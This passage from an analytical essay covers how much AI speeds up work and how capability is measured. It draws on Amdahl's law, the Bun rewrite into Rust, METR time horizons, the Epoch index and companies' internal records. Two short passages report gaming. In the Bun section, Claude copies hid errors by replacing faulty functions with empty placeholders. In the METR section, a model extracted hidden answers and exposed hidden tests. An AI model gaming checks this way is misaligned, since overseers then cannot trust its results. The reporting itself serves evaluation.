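| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times | 1.28 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times | 1.39 times |

GPT-4o was the fastest model and the only one that made the work slower. Retrying slowed the work further because each attempt took 109 minutes to review and usually failed. By the same formula, unlimited retries save time only if the win rate exceeds (M + R)/H, which is about 27 per cent for a very fast model.

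A GPT-5 that answered instantly would raise the one-try speedup only from 1.12 to 1.14. Doubling its win rate to 78 per cent would raise the speedup to about 2. Even a perfect, instantaneous model could not exceed a speedup of 3.7 (404/109) as long as a person spent 109 minutes checking each result.

These estimates probably underrate the models. They assume that a professional discards every losing output, although the graders most often described GPT-5's failures as acceptable but weaker than the human work. Reviewers would also get quicker with practice, and human work needs checking too. But the estimates leave out the damage from the roughly 3 per cent of failures that graders called catastrophic.

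The figures are also for 2025 models. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) revisited the same 220 tasks using recorded times for experts who worked with AI, including time spent prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. Such measurements are better evidence than a formula for what a hypothetical professional would do.

### Amdahl's law

The cap on GDPval's speedup has the same form as a rule from computer engineering called Amdahl's law. Let a project take one unit of time, and let p be the fraction of it that can go faster. The rest, 1 − p, takes as long as before. If the first part runs s times as fast, it takes p/s, so the new total is (1 − p) + p/s. The speedup S of the whole project is the old time divided by the new:

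S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

A 100-day project might consist of 80 days of thinking and 20 of waiting. If the thinking goes 100 times as fast, it takes 0.8 days and the whole project takes 20.8, which is about 4.8 times as fast. Thinking 10,000 times as fast would save less than another day, and the project would still take at least 20 days however fast the thinking became.

AI may have to wait for a chemical reaction, a delivery or a reply from another person. A chip engineer in the discussion of Erdil's essay believed that million-fold speedups were possible, but said that a robot's limbs and cameras could not keep up with them and that the physical world would limit research at much lower speedups. Another participant expects that AI will eventually run a company 10 to 100 times as fast as a human founder, except where it has to wait for other people. Experiments in AI research and reviews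 inside firms cause similar delays.

Amdahl's law treats the slow part as fixed, but a good planner can shrink it. Suppose the 20 days of waiting are all for experiments, and an AI system needs 2.3 times less experimental time, as Opus 5.5 did on TasteVal. The wait would fall to 8.7 days and the whole project to 9.5 days, for a speedup of 10.5. Across the confidence interval for the 2.3 estimate, the speedup would range from 5.5 to 18.6. Better planning would save about 11 days, far more than the further hundredfold increase in thinking speed would.

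A researcher who can predict how an experiment will turn out doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. A naive guess that each score will equal the previous one gives a baseline error, and random variation makes some error unavoidable. The models have already closed half the gap between the two.

Faster thinking may help here indirectly. The researchers also ran a version of Opus 5.0 that had to keep thinking during each experiment until the experiment finished or the model had written 200,000 tokens. This version made numerical predictions, wrote down when it would abandon an experiment and read more widely. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, although the confidence interval, 0.86 to 2.18, is consistent with no improvement. Writing 200,000 tokens takes over an hour at 50 tokens a second but a little over two minutes at 1,500,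 so a faster model could do this much planning without delaying short experiments.

Better planning can reduce the number of slow steps more easily than it can shorten each one. A better planner might need one two-month cell culture instead of three, but could not make the cells grow faster.

### Half a million lines of code in eleven days

A project with little unavoidable waiting can go much faster. Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, consisted of 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted it in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he supervised copies of Anthropic's Claude as they translated the code in 11 days in May 2026.

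Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. By that estimate, the translation was about 33 times faster in wall-clock time and took about a hundredth of the engineers' time. Both figures depend on his estimate, and he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun. He also says that the realistic alternative was not doing the translation.

He ran about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude at once. One copy wrote code, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing copies saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning.

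The gain came from work that copies could divide, and from a reliable way to tell when each part was right. The individual copies were not especially fast. Together, they produced 690 million output tokens in the 11 days before Sumner merged the new code, an average of about 730 a second. One copy of Llama 70B on the Cerebras chips described in the previous section writes text at twice that rate.

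Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks that did not depend on the language Bun was written in, so Sumner could use the same tests on the new version. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days, and fixing the compiler errors took about 12 hours more. Most of the remaining time went on making the program run and pass its tests. Instant translation would have cut the 11 days only to about nine.

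The process still needed a person who could see what was going wrong. Copies of Claude disrupted one another's work by running commands that set aside or discarded changes. Later, some copies made errors disappear by replacing the faulty functions with empty placeholders. Sumner corrected the instructions each time. At Anthropic's public prices, the work would have cost about $165,000.

Sumner lists 19 known faults that the translation introduced and the tests missed, all since fixed. Work continued after the eleventh day, with eleven rounds of security review following the merge. As of 8 July, the Rust version had not yet had a numbered release, although Anthropic had been using the new code in one of its products since June.

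Bun is one of several successes. Anthropic reports that individual developers at the company moved ten code packages, some of them hundreds of thousands of lines long, to new languages in a month. These projects suit AI because the old program defines what the new one should do. A team deciding what to build has no such standard to test against.

### Speed in direct contests

Acting a millisecond earlier may decide a contest where the result depends on who acts first, though finishing an ordinary project that much sooner is worth almost nothing. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where computers buy and sell shares in fractions of a second. A trader who is a nanosecond slower than a rival with the same strategy may lose most of the trades and go from profit to loss.

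Speed can also replace skill. Gwern describes a robot hand that plays rock-paper-scissors using a high-speed camera. It detects the shape the human hand is beginning to form and quickly makes the shape that beats it. It can win every time without any insight into its opponent's psychology.

In the strategy game StarCraft, AI systems such as DeepMind's AlphaStar learned to control individual units with superhuman speed and precision, and could win that way without superior strategy. Researchers found such wins unsatisfying and tried to limit the systems' speed. Gwern points out that an opponent outside a game would have no such limit.

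The speed that counts in a contest is how soon a model responds to an event, and a model that writes quickly can still be slow to start. *Ultra Instinct*, an essay on fast-reacting AI, puts the delay before a typical chat model's first token at about half a second. People adjust their movements about ten times a second, and take turns in conversation nearly as fast. A chat model with that delay would lose at rock-paper-scissors to a much simpler robot that reacts faster.

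The faster side does not always win. Gwern says a somewhat more intelligent controller can make up for a lot of lost speed. Extra speed helps most when the contest moves at machine speed, as in trading or an attack on a computer network. If each side has to move equipment or persuade people before it can act, those steps limit the faster thinker too.

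## How fast capabilities are rising on tests

Most of the case for short timelines rests more on how quickly new models gain abilities that earlier ones lacked than on how fast they think. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Because METR measures task length by the person's time rather than the model's, the horizon reflects how hard a task is, not how fast the AI works.

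### How METR builds a time horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The current set, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* gives the example of speeding up a Python program by using a graphics chip, which takes a specialist about eight hours.

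To measure how long a task takes people, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average. They get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and work as quickly as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its web page tracking the results. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, compared with an ordinary average of two and a half. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

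Each agent attempts every task six times. METR then fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures, which can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b).

P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and H is the 50 per cent horizon. The number b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, P is 1/(1 + 1), or 50 per cent, whatever the value of b.

If H is eight hours and b is 1, the agent has a 50 per cent chance of completing an eight-hour task, an 80 per cent chance of completing a two-hour task and a 20 per cent chance of completing a 32-hour task. Its 80 per cent horizon is therefore two hours. With a smaller b, the curve would be flatter and the 80 per cent horizon shorter.

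METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look up less information. This speed doesn't affect the time horizon, because an agent that finishes a two-hour task in ten minutes gets the same credit as one that takes an hour, as long as both stay within METR's limits on tokens and time.

METR also counts a task as long only if it can't be split into short tasks for different people to do separately. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. A better example is fixing a complex system where each repair reveals the next fault. The longest horizon METR had measured was about 16 hours, but copies of Claude could complete a project as large as the Bun translation partly because they could work on many of its pieces at once.

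### From four minutes to sixteen hours

The table's horizons up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from results METR (2026) published in January. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May, comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
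|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | added May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

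On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake involving regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme shapes in a fitted curve. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The January figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are therefore probably a little high. But a 20 per cent cut is only about a third of a doubling, or a month of progress at the fastest rate METR has estimated.

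From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the horizon grew about 91-fold in 32 months. That is six and a half doublings, at an average of just under five months each. METR fits its trend line to all the leading models instead of only two, and its estimate of the doubling time depends on the line's start date.

| Start of the trend | Doubling time, old task set | Doubling time, new task set | Growth per year, new task set |
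|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The familiar claim that horizons double about every seven months comes from the first row, although 196 days is closer to six and a half months. Many people now put the recent doubling time at about four months, which is close to METR's 131 days.

Part of the apparent acceleration comes from a change in the test tasks. When METR changed its task set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The new tasks lowered the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

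The 89-day estimate is the least certain of the three because it covers the shortest period and METR published no confidence interval for it. The interval for the 131-day estimate is 107 to 161 days. Four months is a more cautious summary of the recent trend, with 89 days as a fast case and seven months as the slow case if growth returns to its older rate.

### From 16 hours to a work-month

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend to tasks that would take a person a working week, month or year. It counts a work-month as 167 hours. The number of doublings needed to get there from 16 hours is

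log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4.

This takes about 10 months if the doubling time is 89 days, 13.5 months if it is four months, and nearly two years if it is seven months. Counting from March 2026, when METR tested the early version of Mythos Preview, the dates are roughly January 2027, spring 2027 and early 2028.

These dates assume that the horizon in March was exactly 16 hours. The next table repeats the calculation for both ends of METR's confidence interval.

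| Horizon in March 2026 | Doublings to 167 hours | At 89 days each | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | 12.6 months | 17 months | 30 months |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 10 months | 13.5 months | 24 months |
| 55 hours | 1.6 | 4.7 months | 6.4 months | 11 months |

The answer ranges from under five months to two and a half years. Uncertainty about the starting point widens this range about as much as the choice of doubling time does, although public arguments are mostly about the doubling time.

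*The Customer Is the Builder* describes its dates as extrapolations that hold only if the trend continues. Its error bands show how the trend line changes when it is fitted to different models, but they leave out the uncertainty in METR's tasks. The paper also omits every model with a time horizon above 16 hours.

Even a model with a 167-hour time horizon might not be able to do a month of an experienced employee's work. METR's human testers start without knowing the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knew the code would finish sooner.

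### How well the horizons stand up to criticism

The long end of METR's scale rests on very few tasks. Thirty-one of the 228 take eight hours or more, and METR has human completion times for only five of those. Only five of the 228 take 16 hours or more, according to Metavert. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little with which to set an upper limit on its ability. METR's David Rein, quoted by Timothy Lee, insisted that the measurement was literally "extremely noisy". Lee concluded that no one could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

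The results on individual tasks are easier to interpret. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Its time horizon could be several hours or a few days, but it is certainly longer than the few minutes that models managed in 2023.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. If those people are unusually fast or slow, every horizon is wrong. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that an error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, and including them would raise the horizons by 28 to 47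 per cent.

But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. If every task really takes twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias ErnestScribbler could not test for. That would make hard tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional, so horizons would appear to grow more slowly than they do.

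*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, found that the time a task takes humans is a good guide overall to how difficult it is for AI, but that the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. GPT-4's horizon falls in that range, so the kink probably affects the early part of the series more than the recent part.

The choice of tasks can also change a horizon. *How to game the METR plot* found only six tasks that take two to four hours, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A company that trained its model on such contests could raise the model's horizon without improving it much at anything else. METR has since made this harder by adding 73 tasks and more than doubling the number that take eight hours or longer.

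Tests in other fields also help to answer the objection. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied similar methods to areas such as self-driving and computer use, though often with less robust data. METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A 16-hour horizon in software therefore does not imply a 16-hour horizon in other fields.

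In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that METR's 80 per cent horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. AISI also found that the newest models were ahead of the earlier trend on its own cybersecurity tasks. The rapid recent pace therefore doesn't depend on METR's tasks alone, although cybersecurity tasks also tend to have clear goals and checkable results.

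Models can also cheat. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR uses automatic searches and human reviewers to find such runs and can then change their scores. Counting a cheating run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting it as a failure may hide an ability to solve the task honestly. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended heavily on how it handled these runs.

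In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus mainly criticises the 50 per cent standard. He calls it a low bar and points out that it does not show reliability, which he considers the key problem with these systems. METR's data on GPT-5 support him. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Even unlimited attempts would probably leave about a third of these tasks unsolved, whereas three attempts would solve 87.5 per cent of them if each attempt had an independent 50 per cent chance of success.

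METR replies that the 80 per cent horizon has grown at a similar rate. In the earlier example with b equal to 1, the 80 per cent horizon is always a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon, so it reaches any given length two doublings later. This would add about six months to the work-month dates at the fastest rate and 14 months at the slowest. For 99 per cent success, the delay would be 6.6 doublings, or more than two years if each takes four months. METR does not report a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Marcus's objection therefore concerns when people could rely on a model for a given task, but it gives no reason to think growth is slower than METR says.

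The series may not continue as it has so far. METR compared straight-line, exponential and hyperbolic curves for models released from 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. METR has seen no sign of a slowdown, but it notes that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so the data could not show a coming slowdown until it began.

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January results, suggests that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, makes up a sizeable share of spending on computing. A company can increase its spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while the amount is small, but once it is a large part of the budget, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. The essay still describes the current rate as suggestive of short timelines, and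 gives a median estimate of three years to artificial general intelligence.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A doubling from one hour to two may not be the same improvement as a doubling from 100 hours to 200. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI ability has equal steps the way a temperature scale does. One degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming, but ten more points on a benchmark may be easy to gain at one stage and very hard at another. Without equal steps, it is hard to show that progress in general AI ability is speeding up. A claim of acceleration is more convincing if measures with different units all show it.

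The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best-known alternative to METR's horizon. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score for each model. The method assumes that a model's result on a benchmark depends on the model's ability C, the benchmark's difficulty D and a number a for how steeply results rise with ability:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

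Epoch finds the values that best fit all the results at once. This makes it possible to compare models that haven't taken all the same tests, and to extend the scale with harder benchmarks as older ones become too easy. The size of a point is arbitrary, so a score of 150 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has a record 170 on the index for mathematics, but it trails Fable 5.1 on software engineering, 164 to 167.

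In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 8. METR's horizons also grew faster from about that time, so the change appears in two measures with different units.

There is less evidence of a second acceleration. A later Epoch estimate, using data up to September 2026, puts growth at 14 points a year since September 2024. Astra came out 13 months after GPT-5 and scored 16 points more, or about 15 points a year. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Marcus notes that even Mythos Preview, which seemed to break METR's chart, was not far from the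 ECI's existing trend. The exception is Anthropic's internal index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that it has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. For publicly released frontier models, the ECI suggests that progress sped up in 2024 and has stayed at about that pace.

People sometimes use the ECI to estimate horizons that METR has not measured. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the score rose by 24 points and the horizon doubled about six times, or once every four points. At that rate, Astra's 16 extra points would imply about four more doublings, to a horizon of more than 50 hours. This estimate assumes the relationship stays the same well beyond the range METR can measure. It also does not cover less tidy work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from company records that such extrapolations greatly overestimate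 AI's ability to do real research tasks.

### How quickly tests run out

Test makers now have trouble keeping ahead of the models. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems. When it came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026. It then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

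The two scores come from different versions of the test. The first had 50 problems. Epoch released a corrected version with 43 in June 2026, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Some of the early scores may have been too low, because an error in the marking key can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong. But such corrections could not explain most of the rise from 5 to 97.6 per cent in 14 months.

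A percentage score can also mislead about speed. If ability rises steadily, the score barely moves while nearly every problem is too hard, climbs quickly as many problems come within reach, and levels off near 100 per cent. The steep middle part can look like a sudden leap in ability, even though ability is still rising at the same rate. Once a model reaches the top, its score doesn't show how far its ability exceeds what the test requires.

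Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, began rising steeply within months of its release. The test consists of small interactive environments whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. At its release in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another.

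The difference came from the harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions. A long game produces more text than a model can easily handle, so some of it has to be dropped. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which treats models from every company alike. It scored 99.9 per cent with ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness, which let it use features OpenAI had designed for managing this information.

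The Standard result is the right one for comparing Astra with other companies' models, and ARC Prize uses it that way. The higher result is a better guide to what Astra can do with tools built for it. More than half of the gain from Opus 5's 30.2 per cent to Astra's 99.9 per cent, almost 70 points in six weeks, comes from the change of harness. The Next Web made a similar point about the two Astra scores in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026).

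The test set-up also affects time horizons, though usually less. Before releasing its new task set, METR ran five models on the old tasks with an older and a newer piece of testing software. With the newer software, the horizon of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fell from 9.2 to 6 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. These changes were within the margins of error, but they are about as large as the progress models make in a few months.

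METR's own tasks had become too easy by early 2026. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new set of tasks as nearly saturated only weeks after its release. To assess Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR used five other tasks, including a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun and a test of conceptual reasoning.

On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's latest tests of public models. METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some that are more open-ended. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, says some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

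The models did worse on tasks that required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has produced much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reward the model at once. It is harder to use for work such as choosing a research direction, where people may disagree about what counts as success or need months to find out whether the work succeeded.

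## Whether test results carry over to real work

Witkin notes that METR lists the automatic scoring of its tasks as one of five "systematic differences" from real ones. At work, one task often depends on another or involves other people, and Timothy Lee writes in Understanding AI that it is sometimes unclear what needs doing.

Until September 2026, people outside the AI companies had little detailed evidence of how much this matters. OpenAI then published a month-by-month record of how often coding agents succeeded at work its research staff gave them. Google released a similar chart with its model Gemini 4 Argon, and OpenAI updated its record in November.

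### Nine minutes at Google, sixteen at OpenAI

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam thinks these records contradict the well-known exponential charts. He gave a sceptic's view of recursive self-improvement in September in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). His November essay, *The Real World vs the Graphs*, makes the fuller case with newer data.

He compares the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time in the company records with the length extrapolated from METR's benchmark. In the records, it is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools. The extrapolation gives roughly six hours for Google, which is 41 times as long, and nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times as long.

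The extrapolation estimates horizons from Epoch Capabilities Index scores, using the rule of thumb that the 80 per cent horizon doubles with about every five points. The longest 80 per cent horizon on METR's chart is about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, but a bit less than half of the nine-hour estimate. The rest of the estimate depends on the rule of thumb rather than a measured result.

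Some published estimates are higher. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal index to estimate that the strongest models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, depicted AI completing tasks of several months by late 2026. Naam calculates that the scenario overestimates real task lengths more than 100-fold. The group has since revised its forecasts, and Naam acknowledges that it had warned of a possible gap between benchmark times and real ones.

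Naam also argues that the gap is growing. He finds that from June to October, OpenAI's 80 per cent task length rose much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or the METR extrapolation implied. If he is right, a couple of years would not be enough for real work to catch up with the benchmarks.

### What OpenAI and Google recorded

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) drew on real requests from staff. The paper uses "researcher" for anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would take, and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. It also excluded any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

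Unlike METR's fixed set, OpenAI's tasks change from month to month, and all the human times are estimates.

The November update, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), covers March to October. The success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied greatly by type of work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) and the iXBT report on the same update.

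| Kind of task at OpenAI | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

News reports described these tasks as completed without human help, but OpenAI's September post counted a task as a success even if a person had intervened. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. If the November rates count success the same way, and people still step in as often, agents finished fewer than 18 per cent of the longest tasks alone.

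OpenAI also said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim and Naam's figure of 16 minutes can both be true, because doing some tasks that take several days is a much weaker requirement than doing four out of five tasks of a given length.

Google's chart covers only one period, so it gives a second estimate of the gap but can't show whether the gap is growing. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's long safety report on the model, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that he often had no way to tell what the scores meant. Anthropic has published no records as detailed as OpenAI's, and in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

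### How much of the gap comes from the comparison

Part of the gap may come from whose time each side counts. METR's testers are skilled but new to each project, and Naam accepts that a specialist might finish some of the tasks up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates describe a specialist that fast, 16 minutes of that person's time would correspond to 160 minutes for METR's testers, and the gap would shrink from 33-fold to 3.3-fold.

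Naam replies that the gaps are much larger than tenfold. But a tenfold correction, the upper limit, would remove about two-thirds of the gap, counted in doublings. If the specialist is only three times as fast, an 11-fold gap remains. OpenAI's September post refers only to the time "a human" would take, so the right correction is unclear.

Staff may also give agents vaguer or harder work than any benchmark includes. A person given a vague request would probably ask a question before starting, and might still get it wrong the first time. Nobody has published a success rate for human colleagues on the same requests, so it isn't clear that people would reach 80 per cent either.

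Changes in what people delegate could make progress look slower or faster than it is. OpenAI found that staff were delegating more high-level and longer tasks during 2026, which would make progress look slower if the tasks within each time range also became harder. But it warned in November that changed delegation might explain part of the improvement. Monitoring runs and technical help had both grown notably by August, and agents are unusually good at both. If half of all requests were for monitoring and half for model-serving code, the average success rate would be 52 per cent. Raising monitoring's share to three-quarters would lift the average to about 66 per cent without any change in the model.

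OpenAI excluded uncertain outcomes, which probably favours the agents. A classifier can settle the outcome more easily when a task has a checkable answer, and models do best on that kind of task. These problems together make the figure of 33 unreliable, but they don't account for the whole gap, because tests that use human judges also find one.

### When people judge the result

SWE-bench is a benchmark of real software faults in which automatic tests decide whether a model's fix works. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* points out that METR re-examined the benchmark and found that project maintainers would not merge about half of the fixes that passed. A model that passes the tests 80 per cent of the time might therefore produce acceptable work only 40 per cent of the time.

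Epoch AI ran a broader test on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models regular jobs, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standards Epoch expects of people. The models had to gather context and use tools, as employees do. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65 per cent of the marking criteria. This doesn't mean that they finished 65 per cent of the jobs well enough to use.

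AI can still improve quickly at this kind of work. In an earlier attempt to automate his own job, the Epoch researcher Anson Ho found that AI failed every task. He forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

Some Google employees doubted that Argon's test scores matched its ability, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*. They found it uneven at programming, particularly at building websites and apps. Other employees believed Google had caught up with its rivals. These anonymous impressions are weaker evidence than Epoch's graded tasks.

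### A constant gap and a growing gap

If AI performance on real work stays a fixed multiple behind performance on benchmarks, both grow at the same rate, but performance on real work reaches each milestone later. For a G-fold gap, the delay is log₂G doublings. A 100-fold gap means a delay of about 6.6 doublings, or 27 months if each takes four months. The table uses the same three doubling times as the previous section.

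| Size of gap | Doublings | Delay at 89 days each | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 10 months | 13 months | 23 months |
| 33-fold (OpenAI) | 5.0 | 15 months | 20 months | 35 months |
| 41-fold (Google) | 5.4 | 16 months | 21 months | 38 months |
| 100-fold | 6.6 | 19 months | 27 months | 47 months |

A delay of this size would rule out most timelines of months that depend on real work, but many forecasts for 2028 or 2029 would still be possible.

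The gap between benchmark results and real work causes a longer delay if it grows than if it stays constant. With a work-month of 167 hours as the milestone, Naam's figures for OpenAI imply that task length must double 4.2 times on the benchmark, from about 8.8 hours, and 9.3 times in real work, from 16 minutes. If both double every four months, the benchmark reaches that length in 17 months and real work in 37, a delay of 20 months. If real work doubles only every eight months, it takes 74 months, a delay of almost five years. The gap keeps widening for as long as the two rates differ.

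OpenAI's published success rates can be used to check roughly which case applies. METR's success curve has two unknowns, the 50 per cent horizon and the steepness, so success rates at two task lengths are enough to calculate both. The results below are based on a single length near the middle of each range, 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
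| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% task length | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| Implied 80% task length | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

By this calculation, the 50 per cent length doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's four. The 80 per cent length would take about a year and a half to double. The gap between the two lengths grew because the curve became flatter, as agents improved much more on long tasks than on short ones.

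The calculation uses only two points, both far above 16 minutes, so the 80 per cent lengths are especially uncertain. The October figure matches Naam's partly by luck, since he adjusted OpenAI's data and this calculation doesn't. The calculation does support his claim of a growing gap at 80 per cent, but at 50 per cent the gap would double only about every 20 months.

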